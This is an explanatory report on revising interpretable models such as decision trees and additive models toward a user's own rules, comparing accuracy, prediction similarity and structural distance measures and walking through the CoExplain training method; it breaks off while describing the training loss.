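# Revising interpretable models toward a user's mental model: accuracy, fidelity and structural similarity

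## What it means to revise a model toward its user's thinking

An interpretable model is a predictive model whose entire prediction rule can be read by a person. A small decision tree is the standard example. Such a model can be accurate and still seem strange to its users because it uses attributes they consider irrelevant or tests them in an order nobody in their field would follow. Revising a model toward its user means changing its attributes, tests, order or thresholds to bring it closer to how the user already reasons, while losing as little accuracy as possible. One way is to train the model with a penalty that grows as the model departs from a reference model, such as a set of rules the user has written.

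### Decision trees and additive models

A decision tree sorts cases by a series of tests. Each test compares one attribute with a threshold, and each outcome leads to another test or to a leaf, which holds the prediction. Suppose a doctor writes a tree for heart risk. It first tests whether a patient's blood pressure is raised, say 140 or above. Both branches then test whether cholesterol is raised, say 240 or above. Patients with both raised get the prediction "high risk", patients with one raised get "medium", and patients with neither get "low". The tree has four leaves and three tests, because the cholesterol test appears on both branches.

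A tree's topology is the arrangement of its tests, ignoring the threshold values. Moving the first threshold from 140 to 135 keeps the topology the same but changes the prediction for every patient whose pressure lies between the two. Testing cholesterol first changes the topology but no predictions, because the rule only counts how many of the two readings are raised. The structural similarity of two trees therefore doesn't determine how similar their predictions are.

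Some people find decision trees hard to read. Among the lay people interviewed for *EUCA* (2021), a framework for explaining AI to end users, one called the decision tree "the most logical one", but others found it harder to read than other kinds of explanation, and many looked only at the branch for their own case. Drawing the tree as a flowchart helps somewhat. *Editable XAI* (Chen, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes CoExplain, a system in which people and a learning algorithm edit a decision tree together. Its pilot users found a flowchart more intuitive than the same rules in programming syntax.

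A generalised additive model (GAM) reaches its prediction by adding up points. It has one curve per attribute, called a shape function, which turns the attribute's value into a number:

score = constant + f₁(blood pressure) + f₂(cholesterol)

If each curve is a step from 0 to 1 at the doctor's threshold and the constant is zero, scores of 0, 1 and 2 correspond to low, medium and high risk, and the GAM reproduces the tree exactly. More often the curves rise gradually, so pressures of 139 and 141 add nearly the same amount to the score. A user who disagrees with a GAM can point to where a curve falls and say it should rise. Unlike a tree, a plain GAM cannot express a combination, such as cholesterol counting only when blood pressure is also raised.

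### Mental models, and why a readable model may still fail its user

A mental model is a person's idea of how a decision is or should be made. Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues (2019), in *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, describe it as well-developed knowledge of a system that helps a user interpret, predict and mentally simulate that system. The concept comes from cognitive psychology. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) quotes the psychologist Philip Johnson-Laird, for whom understanding meant having "a working model of the phenomenon in your mind".

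A user's mental model may be of the task or of the machine. A doctor has ideas about heart disease long before she uses any software, and only later forms ideas about how the software rates her patients. Following earlier research, *From Use to Oversight* (2026) divides mental models of the machine into functional ones, about how to use it, and structural ones, about how it works. Revision tries to make the machine work more like the user's mental model of the task, so that she can use what she already knows to understand the machine.

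Researchers can test whether she can do so. Mueller and colleagues recommend asking people to predict what an AI system will do in given cases, including cases it gets wrong. The doctor might assume that the software follows her own tree when it actually runs one that an algorithm fitted to hospital records, which starts with age and maximum heart rate. If she predicts its output without reading that tree, she will be wrong for exactly those patients for whom the two trees give different outputs.

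A user may also refuse to use a model that contradicts her expectations. Ngai, Bradbury and Homm (2026), in *Interactive Machine Learning Interfaces for Disease Risk Prediction*, had 15 people explore a diabetes-risk tool loaded with a sample patient's data. Trust weakened when the output contradicted what people expected. One participant, who saw the predicted risk go up as weight went down, said that trust would come more easily if the tool "did what I thought it was going to do". This evidence comes from interviews with a small group of the researchers' own contacts, most with a scientific or technical background. The participant may also have been right to be suspicious, because the tool changed weight while holding cholesterol fixed. Ngai and colleagues point out that this can produce patients unlike any in the training data. Similarly, a clinician in *Advancing Human-Centered AI in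 Clinical Decision Support*, a study of HIV care, said they would probably open the explanation only when the system's risk rating differed from their own.

People may even give up accuracy to keep their own reasoning. Before building CoExplain, Chen and colleagues asked 14 people at a university to write rules for predicting income, house prices and heart disease, and gave them a more accurate guideline rule for each task. Most preferred rules that followed their own logic. One participant said, "The more I focused on accuracy, like, the less I used logic." None of them had anything at stake in the predictions, so their preferences may not show what a doctor or a lender would accept at work.

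A designer can respond by changing only the explanation, not the model. Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, interviewed ten people about how they spot fake reviews, then used the cues they named to prompt a language model for explanations of a classifier's verdicts. In a comparison with 166 participants, these explanations had advantages over highlighted words in understandability, satisfaction and perceived trust. But the classifier itself did not change, so an explanation in the reader's own terms could satisfy the reader and still misdescribe how the classifier reached its verdict. Revising an interpretable model avoids that risk because the user reads the same rule that makes the prediction.

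### Regularisation and distillation

Training a model ordinarily means searching for the one that makes the fewest or smallest errors on a set of examples. Regularisation adds a penalty, so that the search favours models with some chosen property:

objective = error on the data + λ × penalty

The number λ (lambda) sets how much each change counts against a tree, relative to its error rate. Suppose the fitted tree gets 20% of patients wrong and differs from the doctor's tree by four changes, while the doctor's own tree gets 22% wrong. The fitted tree then scores 0.20 + 4λ and the doctor's tree scores 0.22. Lower scores are better, so the doctor's tree is preferred when λ exceeds 0.005. A tree with only one or two changes may score better than both, and the purpose of revision is to find it.

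Wang, Oh and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Credible Models*, used a penalty of this sort to deal with models that are readable but unconvincing. When two attributes are correlated, a standard penalty that favours short models may keep the one that is merely associated with the outcome and drop the one that doctors know matters. Their penalty favours attributes that experts have listed as important. On two large tasks of ranking patients by risk, the resulting models relied much more on established risk factors and still predicted well. Wang and colleagues also insisted that a model should follow expert knowledge only where the data support it, since experts can be wrong.

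Distillation means training a simple model on the predictions of a complex one. In CoExplain, for instance, a neural network learns from the true labels, and a decision tree then learns from the network's outputs. The user reads and edits the tree, while the network makes the predictions.

### Three meanings of "fidelity"

The word "fidelity" is ambiguous when there is a revised model, a reference model and perhaps a network behind them. Writers have used it, or "faithfulness", to mean agreement with the expert's original rules or agreement with a network, and readers easily take it to mean correctness. The rest of this report uses the separate names below.

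*Predictive accuracy* is the share of cases in a stated dataset for which a model's prediction matches the true label. If the doctor's tree puts 80 of 100 patients in the correct group, its predictive accuracy on those patients is 80%.

*Prediction similarity* is the share of cases on which the revised model and the reference model make the same prediction, right or wrong. If the doctor's tree is right on 80 of the 100 patients and the revised tree agrees with it on 90, the revised tree's accuracy can be anywhere from 70% to 90%. It is 90% if the revised tree is right and the doctor's wrong on all ten patients on which they differ, and 70% if the reverse is true. High similarity therefore limits how much the two models' accuracy can differ, but doesn't determine which model is more accurate.

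In research on explainable AI, *explanation fidelity* usually means the share of cases on which an explanation predicts the same as the model it explains. The review *Unifying VXAI* (2025) lists 34 works, going back to 1995, that compare the outputs of a simple stand-in with those of the original model. In CoExplain, average fidelity was between 96.5% and 97.5% on the three tasks, so the tree shown on the screen gave a different answer from the network in roughly three cases in a hundred. When the tree itself makes the predictions, fidelity doesn't apply because there is no separate network to compare it with.

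*Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (2026) states that agreement with a model does not measure accuracy against observed outcomes, and *Faithful to What?* (Eshbaugh, 2025) shows how much the two can differ. Eshbaugh trained models to predict medical insurance costs and scored them by R², which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for a model no better than always guessing the average. A neural network scored 0.87 on the true costs, and a plain linear model trained on the same data scored 0.78. A second linear model, trained to copy the network, scored 0.92 against the network's outputs but only 0.67 on the true costs, which was worse than the plain linear model.

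Chen and colleagues add another usage, "user-AI faithfulness", for how often a person correctly guesses the AI's output. This describes the person, so it can simply be called how well users predict the model.

### Two starting points

Revision can begin with an accurate fitted model and move it toward the user. *Falling Rule Lists* (2014) reports research from 2001 in which medical experts were more willing to use models whose predictions moved in only one direction as an attribute increased, and says that in many cases this restriction did not reduce accuracy. *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (Vallon, Overman and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result on accuracy from a much larger test, which predicted ten-year survival for 85,432 men treated for prostate cancer. The original model sometimes predicted better survival for patients with more advanced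 tumours. The researchers surveyed five clinicians, chose nine attributes, such as age and tumour stage, for which predicted survival should never rise as the value increases, and retrained the model under those constraints. The AUC, which is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen survivor above a randomly chosen non-survivor, was 0.77 before and after.

That is encouraging, but the model was XGBoost, which combined too many trees for anyone to read through and was flexible enough to accommodate nine restrictions. A tree with three tests is far less flexible. The clinicians also supplied only directions, not a whole model to imitate.

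The other route starts with the user's rules and revises them to fit the data. Researchers on expert systems worked on this in the early 1990s, calling it theory revision or theory refinement. *Bias-Driven Revision of Logical Domain Theories* (Koppel, Feldman and Segre, 1994) sets the goal as a rule base that fits the examples and stays as faithful as possible to the original. The paper illustrates this with an investor's rules for buying shares in a soft-drink company, where the rules give the wrong answer on four of six examples. The method assigns each part of the rules a probability of being sound and looks for the most probable set of repairs that gets every example right.

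Getting every example right makes sense only if the examples contain no errors. *Theory Refinement on Bayesian Networks* (Buntine, 2013), which dates from the early 1990s, addresses data that may contain them. Ten unusual new patients should not overturn an expert's model that rests on long experience, but perhaps they should overturn a guess. Buntine therefore had experts draw the links in their models in shades of grey, using black for influences they were certain of and paler shades for those they doubted. Choosing the most probable model, given both the expert's views and the data, is then a form of regularisation. It amounts to minimising misfit to the data plus a penalty for departing from the expert's model, which is heaviest where the expert was surest.

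Both routes can use the same penalties, but the result depends heavily on the reference model. Staying close to the doctor's own tree keeps the model familiar to her, but also keeps her mistakes. If the reference is last year's fitted tree, the model stays stable from one year to the next but becomes no more familiar to her. A model that is "90% similar" to its reference may therefore be one she recognises or one she has never understood.

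The reference can also be too different from any accurate model to revise gradually. *Connectionist Theory Refinement* observed in 1997 that when an accurate set of rules differs greatly in structure from the initial set, programs that revise rules step by step either get stuck near where they began or discard whole rules and learn new ones from scratch. It also matters whether the user or the algorithm writes the first rules. Chen and colleagues had participants write rules first, then used an algorithm to improve them. They warn that starting with machine-written rules may bias users toward the machine's suggestions, while users who start alone may overlook patterns visible only in data.

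A written rule is only a proxy for a mental model. People leave things out when they write rules down, and some of the 14 participants rejected the guideline that the researchers had given them as background knowledge. A model's closeness to a reference model is therefore evidence that it is close to a user's thinking only to the extent that the user would accept the reference as their own.

### The question and the evidence

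Revising an interpretable model toward its user's way of thinking raises two questions, how much accuracy the model must give up and whether the user is better off afterwards. Mathematical results on how many different models reach nearly the same accuracy indicate how much room there is for choice. Experiments that retrain a tree while keeping it close to an earlier one measure how much accuracy is lost by preserving the structure, usually with no user involved. User studies can test whether people predict, trust or use a familiar model better, and reports from practice show what experts change when they can edit a model themselves. The CoExplain study comes closest to addressing both questions, since it trains with penalties on both predictions and structure and then measures how people respond to the result. Working out how much accuracy is lost for closeness requires a measure of closeness,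 which is harder to agree on for the structure of two trees than for their predictions.

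## How to measure whether two models are alike

To measure the structural similarity of two trees, researchers must decide whether the order of two tests matters and how much a moved threshold counts compared with a missing attribute. They have decided differently, so two trees can be identical by one measure and clearly different by another.

### Agreement on predictions

Prediction similarity is the share of cases on which two models give the same output. In *Interpretable Differencing of Machine Learning Models*, Haldar, Saha and colleagues (2023) score each case 0 if two classifiers agree and 1 if they differ, so the average score is the share of cases on which they disagree. The calculation needs no true labels, so a hospital can do it for patients whose outcomes it doesn't yet know. If the doctor's threshold for raised blood pressure moves from 140 to 135, and 12 of 100 patients have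 pressures from 135 to 139, those 12 get a new prediction and prediction similarity is 88%.

The similarity figure depends on which cases are compared. In a clinic where nobody's pressure falls in that band, the same two trees agree on every patient. The figure also rises when one outcome is much more common than the other. If two models each independently rate 90% of patients as low risk and 10% as high, they agree on 82% of patients (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), so a similarity of 85% would be only slightly better than chance.

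A percentage also doesn't show where the models disagree. To find out, Haldar and colleagues fit a small decision tree to each model's outputs, make the two trees share their upper tests, and list the conditions under which the trees give different answers. For the doctor, the list would have one entry, pressures from 135 to 139.

Two decision trees can be compared without a dataset. *Efficient & Correct Predictive Equivalence for Decision Trees* (2025) gives a fast procedure for deciding whether two trees agree on every possible case. The procedure takes each pair of paths, one from each tree, that end in different predictions, and checks whether any case could follow both. Between the doctor's tree and a version that tests cholesterol first, there are ten such pairs. Each contains a contradiction, such as cholesterol both above and below 240, so the trees are equivalent. The tree with the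 135 threshold fails the same check, because a patient with a pressure of 137 and cholesterol of 250 is "medium" in one tree and "high" in the other.

*An Approach to Evaluating Learning Algorithms for Decision Trees* (2020) measures agreement over rules instead of cases, where a rule is one path from the top of the tree to a leaf. A rule that covers two patients counts as much as one that covers two hundred. This helps when checking a tree's logic, but it is a poor guide to how many patients a change would affect.

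### Tree edit distance

Tree edit distance is the smallest number of single-node changes that turns one tree into another. There are three operations: deleting a node, which attaches its children to its parent; inserting a node, which does the reverse; and updating a node, which replaces its label, for instance "blood pressure 140 or above" with "cholesterol 240 or above". In the simplest version, each operation counts as 1. Kaizhong Zhang and Dennis Shasha published the standard algorithm for computing the distance in 1989, and *Revisiting the tree edit distance and its backtracing* (Paaßen, 2018) explains it for newcomers.

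Trying every sequence of edits would take far too long. The algorithm instead solves small comparisons first and builds larger ones out of them. Let F and G be pieces of the two trees, and let v and w be the top nodes of their rightmost branches. The distance between F and G is the smallest of three sums:

- the distance from F without v to G, plus 1 for deleting v
- the distance from F to G without w, plus 1 for inserting w
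- the distance between what hangs below v and what hangs below w, plus the distance between what lies to their left, plus 1 if the labels of v and w differ

Each sum uses only smaller pieces, whose distances the algorithm has already stored.

The doctor's tree has seven nodes: three tests and four leaves. Putting cholesterol first changes the top test from blood pressure to cholesterol and both lower tests from cholesterol to blood pressure. The leaves are still high, medium, medium and low, in that order. So the edit distance is 3, although no patient's prediction changes.

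Three edits are a lot for a tree of seven nodes and very few for a tree of a hundred, so some researchers adjust for size. *Similarity Measures based on Local Game Trees* (2019), which compares trees of moves in games, uses

similarity = 1 − 2e / (n₁ + n₂ + e)

where e is the edit distance and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of nodes. The doctor's tree and its reordered version score 1 − 6/17, or 0.65. Two trees of a hundred nodes that differ by three edits score 0.97.

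The edit distance also depends on how a programmer encodes the trees. If a node's label contains the attribute and the threshold, any change to the threshold adds 1 to the distance, however small the change. If the label contains only the attribute, thresholds don't affect the distance. The order of the branches matters too. Rewriting the doctor's first test as "below 140" and swapping its two branches leaves the rule unchanged, but the edit distance is 5, one for the test and four for the leaves. A distance that ignored branch order would avoid this, but Zhang, Statman and Shasha (1992), in *On the editing distance between unordered labeled trees*, showed that computing it is NP-complete even for binary trees, so no known method is fast on all large inputs. For small decision trees, an easy remedy is to write every test in the same direction.

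CoExplain uses Zhang and Shasha's algorithm to compare a revised tree with the user's own.

### Path distance

Bertsimas and Digalakis (2023), in *Improving Stability in Decision Tree Models*, object that edit distances depend heavily on how a tree is represented and treat logically equivalent trees as different. They wanted to know how much a hospital's tree changes after retraining on new patients. Their measure treats a tree as a collection of paths, each made up of a range for each attribute and a prediction, and ignores the order of the tests along a path. In the doctor's tree, one path covers patients with blood pressure of 140 or above and cholesterol below 240, and predicts "medium".

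Take a path with lower and upper limits l and u on some attribute, and a path in the other tree with limits l′ and u′. If R is the attribute's full range in the data, the distance between the paths is

d = Σ ( |u − u′| + |l − l′| ) / 2R, plus c if the predictions differ

where the sum runs over all numerical attributes. Attributes with categories, such as blood type, add the share of categories that one path allows and the other excludes. The constant c sets how much a different prediction counts. Bertsimas and Digalakis suggest twice the maximum depth of the trees, which gives ranges and predictions equal weight.

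Suppose age runs from 0 to 100 and a path covers everyone under 40. Moving the threshold to 50 changes the path's upper limit by 10, which adds 10/200, or 0.05, to the distance. Moving it to 80 instead adds 40/200, or 0.20. The lower limit of the path on the other side of the test moves by the same amount, so in a tree with only this test the totals are 0.10 and 0.40. In tree edit distance, each move is a single edit.

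To compare two trees, the method pairs each path in one tree with a path in the other so that the total distance is as small as possible. This is a standard matching problem that computers solve quickly. If one tree has more paths, each unpaired path adds a weight to the total, equal to the share of the range that the path covers, summed over the attributes it tests. The method then divides the total by 2ᴰ(2D + c), the most that two trees of depth D can differ, to get a percentage.

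The doctor's tree and its reordered version consist of the same four paths, so their distance is 0. The table compares this distance with those for other changes to the doctor's tree, assuming that pressures run from 80 to 200, cholesterol runs from 120 to 360, and c is 4.

| Change to the doctor's tree | Patients with a new prediction | Edit distance | Path distance (% of maximum) |
|---|---|---|---|
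| Test cholesterol first | None | 3 | 0 (0%) |
| Move the pressure threshold from 140 to 135 | Pressure 135 to 139 | 1 | 0.08 (0.3%) |
| Move the pressure threshold from 140 to 170 | Pressure 140 to 169 | 1 | 0.50 (1.6%) |
| Predict "low" for everyone with normal pressure | Normal pressure, raised cholesterol | 2 | 1.25 (3.9%) |
| Predict "medium" instead of "high" when both are raised | Both raised | 1 | 4.00 (12.5%) |

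Path distances are small percentages even for drastic changes, because two trees almost never differ by the maximum amount. When Bertsimas and Digalakis randomly moved every threshold in trees fitted to medical data by up to 100% of its value, the average distance was only 12.5%. A path distance of 5% therefore doesn't mean that two trees are 95% the same.

They also fitted a tree to half of a dataset on patients with sarcoma, a type of cancer, and then refitted it to all of the data. With the usual method, the first tree used five attributes and had a depth of four, while the second used two attributes and had a depth of two. The distance between them was 11.21%. A method that selects for stability produced two trees that differed only in one threshold, which moved by about 7% of the attribute's range, and the distance between them was 0.18%.

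However, path distance sometimes depends on the order of the tests. *Leveraging Predictive Equivalence in Decision Trees* (McTavish, Boner and colleagues, 2025) discusses a rule that gives a positive prediction only if two conditions hold. Suppose the doctor wants to flag patients only when pressure and cholesterol are both raised. Her tree can test pressure first and stop if it is normal, or test cholesterol first and stop if that is normal. The two trees flag exactly the same patients, but the first has a path for everyone with normal pressure, whatever their cholesterol, and the second doesn't. With the ranges used in the table, their path distance is 0.5, the same as for moving the pressure threshold by 30 points. Reordering leaves the distance at 0 only when both trees divide the patients into the same groups.

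Bertsimas and Digalakis present their measure as a metric, which requires, among other things, that the direct distance between two trees never exceed the distance by way of a third. Their written proof covers trees with equal numbers of paths (one per leaf), and the requirement can fail when the numbers differ. Suppose tree A predicts "low" below age 20 and "high" from 20 upward, tree B switches at 90 instead, and tree C predicts "low" for everyone. With c at 2, the distance is 0.70 from A to B and 0.15 from B to C, a total of 0.85, but the direct distance from A to C is 1.20. This happens because the weight of the leftover path can be much larger than the difference the path makes. The problem matters for revision because adding or dropping a test usually changes the number of leaves.

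### Mean Squared Shape function distance

A generalised additive model has no paths to match, but it does have one curve for each attribute. Côté and Côté (2026), in *Quantifying structural stability of transparent models for general insurance pricing*, compare an old and a new version of such a model curve by curve. For each case, take the difference between the old and new curve at that case's value, square it, and add up the results over all attributes. The average over all cases is the Mean Squared Shape function distance, or MSS:

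MSS = average over cases of [ (g₁ − f₁)² + (g₂ − f₂)² + … ]

Here f₁ and f₂ are the old curves and g₁ and g₂ are the new ones. If a model leaves out an attribute, that attribute's curve counts as zero everywhere. If the models also contain terms for pairs of attributes, each pair adds one squared difference.

The MSS is a sum over attributes, so it shows which curve changed. Côté and Côté refitted models of how often car owners make insurance claims, using a dataset of 163,212 policyholders. In the GAM, the car's age accounted for by far the largest part of the change, and the old and new curves differed mainly for the oldest cars. A measure based on predictions could have shown that premiums had shifted, but not exactly how much each attribute contributed.

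The MSS can be large even when no prediction changes. Suppose the hospital's records contain two cholesterol readings for each patient, from two laboratories that always agree. Let z be the reading, rescaled so that its average is 0 and its average square is 1. The old model adds z points for the first laboratory's reading and nothing for the second's, and the new model does the opposite. Every patient gets the same score from both models, but each curve has changed by z, so the MSS is 1 + 1 = 2. If the new model instead split the effect equally between the two readings, the MSS would be 0.5, and every score would still be the same.

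The change still matters, though. If the second laboratory later recalibrates its equipment, the two models will give different scores. A doctor who trusts only the first laboratory would also have good reason to prefer the old model. The two models make equal predictions only for patients like those in the records.

Raising one whole curve by a point and lowering another by a point changes no patient's prediction. Côté and Côté centre each curve so that it averages zero over the training data, which avoids counting such shifts as differences between the models.

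### What structure implies about predictions

If two trees have the same tests, thresholds and leaf predictions in the same places, they must give the same output for every case. But trees that give the same outputs can have different structures, as the reordered tree and the two cholesterol readings show. Côté and Côté found the same pattern for individual policyholders. A small structural change came with a small change in the predicted number of claims, but a large structural change often didn't change the prediction much, because differences in several curves cancelled out.

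For additive models this can be made exact. The change in a patient's score is the sum of the changes in the curves, and the square of a sum of k numbers is at most k times the sum of their squares. So if a model has k curves and its constant stays the same, the average squared change in score is at most k times the MSS. With the two cholesterol readings, the limit is 2 × 2 = 4 and the actual change is 0. The constant must stay the same for the limit to hold because the MSS leaves it out. In the insurance models, which predict on a logarithmic scale, adding 0.1 to the constant would raise every predicted claim rate by about 10.5%, but the MSS would be zero.

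A small path distance between trees does not give the same guarantee. Path distance measures the shift in a threshold relative to the attribute's range and ignores how many patients fall between the old and new thresholds. Moving the doctor's threshold from 140 to 135 gives a distance of 0.3% whether 1% or 40% of patients have a pressure between those values. A small MSS does limit the change in scores, because the MSS averages over actual cases.

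Identical topology guarantees even less. Raising the doctor's thresholds to 200 for pressure and 360 for cholesterol leaves the arrangement of tests unchanged, but nearly every patient is now "low". The revised tree agrees with the original almost exclusively on patients who were already "low". A system that preserves a user's topology while retraining the thresholds can therefore produce a tree that looks like hers but gives very different predictions.

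The opposite case, trees that look different but make the same predictions, is common in practice. McTavish and colleagues listed every tree up to three tests deep whose error, with a small penalty for each leaf, came within 0.02 of the best. For COMPAS, a dataset used to predict whether people will be arrested within two years of leaving prison, there were 12,785 such trees on average but only 2,135 different sets of predictions. Many duplicates were trivial, with a last test whose two outcomes led to the same prediction. Removing those left 3,913 trees, almost half of which were still duplicates. A dataset about accepting shopping coupons had 666 trees, 136 after the trivial duplicates were removed, and 55 different sets of predictions. Someone revising a model can often pick the duplicate whose form the user knows best without losing accuracy.

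### Which measure matches what people find familiar

The main disagreement is over whether the order of tests in a tree should matter. Bertsimas and Digalakis want reordered trees with the same paths to count as identical, since they apply the same conditions to every case. *Cluster-Based Random Forest Visualization and Interpretation* (2025), which reviews ways of comparing trees, likewise lists sensitivity to order as a drawback of some structural measures. Ignoring order is reasonable if the aim is to compare what trees compute, but a user who reads a tree from the top may care which test comes first.

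Order also has practical effects. If a tree tests blood pressure first and a patient's reading is missing, a reader cannot get past that test, even if normal cholesterol would have settled the prediction. If one test costs more than another, their order affects the total cost. McTavish and colleagues show that Gini importance, a common way of scoring attributes, can rate one attribute as twice as important as another in one tree and half as important in an equivalent tree. A doctor might similarly assume that the first test matters most.

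The closest evidence on how users react comes from remarks by people who used CoExplain. When the system suggested swapping age and cholesterol, one participant told Chen and colleagues that "it was not my original order, I think I am a bit confused". Edit distance counts such a swap, but path distance can be zero. Remarks about thresholds favour path distance, which separates small changes from large ones, while edit distance does not. One participant welcomed new values because they were close to the original ones, and another considered a small change to blood pressure minor but a large change to cholesterol wrong. Another participant complained that the revised tree had dropped bathrooms and bedrooms from a rule about house prices. Both measures would count that change, but neither gives extra weight to an attribute the user considers essential. One person was happy to have the whole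 tree reorganised, expecting the AI's version to be better.

These few comments come from an interview study and concern whether people accepted a change, which isn't quite the same as finding the result familiar. They still suggest that a measure of familiarity should count both order and the size of threshold changes. It might also let users mark the attributes they most want to keep.

No study seems to have asked people how familiar pairs of decision trees or GAMs are and then checked which distance best predicts their answers. Bertsimas and Digalakis argue that a physician would probably trust the sarcoma tree with a slightly changed threshold more than the one that lost three attributes. This is plausible, but they did not test it. In related work on diagrams, *Learning Human Detected Differences in Directed Acyclic Graphs* (2024) concerns the differences people notice between drawings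 of networks of arrows, and cites a 2018 study of how people judge whether such drawings are similar. Decision trees are drawn this way too, so the research may help predict which revisions a user will notice. But a doctor may find a threshold moved from 140 to 170 stranger than a complete rearrangement of the boxes, even though only one digit changes on the screen.

For GAMs, what people notice may differ from what the MSS measures. The MSS gives little weight to parts of a curve with few cases, but a new bump at the far end of a plotted curve is as visible as one in the middle. A user may object to that bump even though it affects almost nobody.

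## Training a decision tree with two penalties

CoExplain's training objective penalises a revised tree for differing from the user's tree in its predictions and in its structure, with structural difference measured by tree edit distance. Gradient descent, the usual way to minimise such an objective, adjusts each number in a model in the direction that lowers the objective. This works only if a small adjustment has a small, measurable effect, which isn't the case for decision trees. Moving a threshold from 140 to 139.9 usually changes no prediction, and replacing blood pressure with age in a split isn't a small adjustment. Chen and colleagues therefore translate the user's tree into a neural network, train the network, and fit a new tree to its outputs. The user sees the old and new trees side by side and can accept all or some of the changes.

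### From tree to network

A neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds a constant called a bias, and applies a simple function to the total. CoExplain's parser creates two neurons for each test in the tree, one per outcome. For the doctor's test of whether blood pressure is 140 or above, one neuron calculates pressure − 140 and the other calculates 140 − pressure. The neuron with the positive total outputs 1, and the other outputs 0. The threshold appears in the network only as a bias, −140 in one neuron and +140 in the other.

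Later layers combine these outputs along each path of the tree. They use the Łukasiewicz operations, which extend AND and OR to values between 0 and 1:

p AND q = max(0, p + q − 1)

p OR q = min(1, p + q)

When p and q are 0 or 1, these formulas give ordinary logic. In the doctor's tree, AND joins "pressure raised" and "cholesterol raised" on the path to "high", and OR joins the two paths that lead to "medium". If a path ends early, its value passes through the remaining layers unchanged.

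Each layer needs at least two neurons per test, and the number of layers depends on the tree's depth. Chen and colleagues limited trees in their user study to four levels and 16 leaves. Such a tree has at most 15 tests, so it needs 30 neurons per layer, or about 150 in all. A full tree of ten levels would need 20,460 neurons.

A network of the minimum size would have little capacity to learn anything beyond the doctor's own tests. So that it can learn new ones, such as a test of age, the parser adds spare neurons whose weights and biases are all zero, a step called zero padding. If these values start at exactly zero, the spare neurons add little capacity. In the later layers, a spare neuron outputs zero and nothing depends on it, so its gradient is zero and gradient descent never changes it. Spare neurons in the first layer can change, but they start out identical and receive identical updates,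 so they stay identical. Programmers normally avoid both problems by starting from small random weights. CoExplain's software may do so too, although the paper doesn't mention it.

### What gradual tests do to the rule

A neuron that jumps from 0 to 1 at the threshold is no better for gradient descent than the original test. CoExplain therefore replaces the jump with a sigmoid, a smooth S-shaped curve. If a case passes a test by a margin m, the neuron outputs

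1 / (1 + e⁻ᵐ)

The value of a soft test is 0.5 at the threshold, 0.73 for a margin of 1 unit and 0.99 for a margin of 5. If a patient passes two tests by 1 unit each, the AND of the two is 0.73 + 0.73 − 1 = 0.46. With three such tests it is 0.19, and with four it is 0, although the patient has passed every test. Chen and colleagues write that parsing can convert a tree exactly into a network, but the conversion is exact only for hard tests.

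Low values are harmless if the correct leaf still scores highest, as it does in the doctor's four-leaf tree. When leaves are at different depths, the wrong leaf can score highest. For example, the doctor's other rule flags a patient only when both readings are raised, and stops at once if pressure is normal. A patient who exceeds each threshold by half a unit scores 0.62 on each test, so the path to "flag" gets 0.24. The leaf for normal pressure depends on only one test and gets 0.38, so the network doesn't flag this patient, although the tree does.

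The problem grows with the number of tests. The table shows a tree that applies several tests in sequence and gives the opposite prediction as soon as one fails. The patient passes every test by 1 unit.

| Tests in a row | Value of the correct leaf | Value of the leaf for failing the first test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 0.46 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 0.19 | 0.27 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.27 |

In a tree of this kind with n tests, a patient who passes them all by the same margin gets the tree's answer only if that margin exceeds the natural logarithm of n. This threshold is 0.69 for two tests, 1.10 for three and 1.39 for four. In a full tree with four tests on every path, a patient who passes each by 1 unit gets 0 at all sixteen leaves, so the network cannot choose among them.

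How often this happens depends on the units. If pressure enters the network in ordinary units, a reading of 150 passes the test by 10 and the sigmoid is almost exactly 1. If the software rescales attributes so that one unit is a standard deviation, margins below 1 are common. Yes-or-no attributes are the worst case. One of the paper's income rules tests whether marital status is above 0.5, and if the only values are 0 and 1, the margin is always half a unit. If a rule predicts high income only for married people with investment gains and stops at "low" for the unmarried, the newly parsed network would predict "low" for everybody.

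A programmer could fix this by making the curve steeper. Multiplying the margin by 10 turns a margin of half a unit into an output of 0.99. But a steep curve is nearly flat except close to the threshold, so fewer patients influence where the threshold moves. Training can also correct some of the error, because the network learns from the true labels. Chen and colleagues report a fidelity of about 97% for the trained network. They don't report how often the newly parsed network agrees with the user's tree, which would show how close to the user's rule training begins.

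### Adjusting thresholds or the whole tree

The user can ask for two kinds of improvement. Threshold enhancement changes only the biases in the first layer, so the doctor's threshold of 140 might become 137 while her tests stay in the same places. Topology enhancement can change every weight and bias, including those of the spare neurons, so it can add, drop or reorder tests and bring in attributes that the user left out.

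After topology enhancement, the network generally no longer corresponds to any small tree, so CoExplain distils it into a tree using CART. This standard algorithm adds one test at a time, choosing the one that best separates the remaining cases by the network's predictions. The software repeats the distillation at every training batch to check how the tree is developing.

The paper describes the same distillation step for threshold enhancement, where it seems unnecessary and somewhat risky. The new thresholds are already in the biases, so a program could copy them into the user's tree. CART doesn't take that tree into account and may split on cholesterol first if that separates the network's outputs slightly better. Copying would require moving the two biases of each pair together, because otherwise one neuron could put the threshold at 137 and its partner at 139.

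Users can also protect parts of their tree. To lock a threshold, CoExplain freezes the two biases that hold it. To lock a rule during topology enhancement, it can freeze the corresponding neurons, but Chen and colleagues warn that this may be too restrictive and reduce accuracy. Their alternative is to weight changes to that rule more heavily in the edit distance. If the doctor cares most about her cholesterol test, replacing it might count as five edits instead of one.

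Ross (2018) argued in *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations* that a penalty is safer than an absolute ban, because people's instructions to a model may be imprecise and strong evidence can outweigh a penalty. Ross was writing about people who mark attributes as irrelevant, but the argument applies equally to a doctor who locks a test she half remembers from a textbook. Some users may still want a ban, for instance when a hospital's protocol fixes the threshold. Freezing neurons doesn't fully enforce one, because CART builds the displayed tree from the network's outputs and may choose a different test.

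### The loss and the two sliders

The full training objective, or loss, has three terms:

loss = data + λb × behaviour + λt × topology

The data term compares the network's predictions with the true labels using cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the correct answer. This loss is 0.11 for a probability of 0.9 and 0.69 for a probability of 0.5. The behaviour term also uses cross-entropy, but compares the revised model's predictions with those of the user's tree. The topology term is based on the edit distance between the revised tree and the user's.

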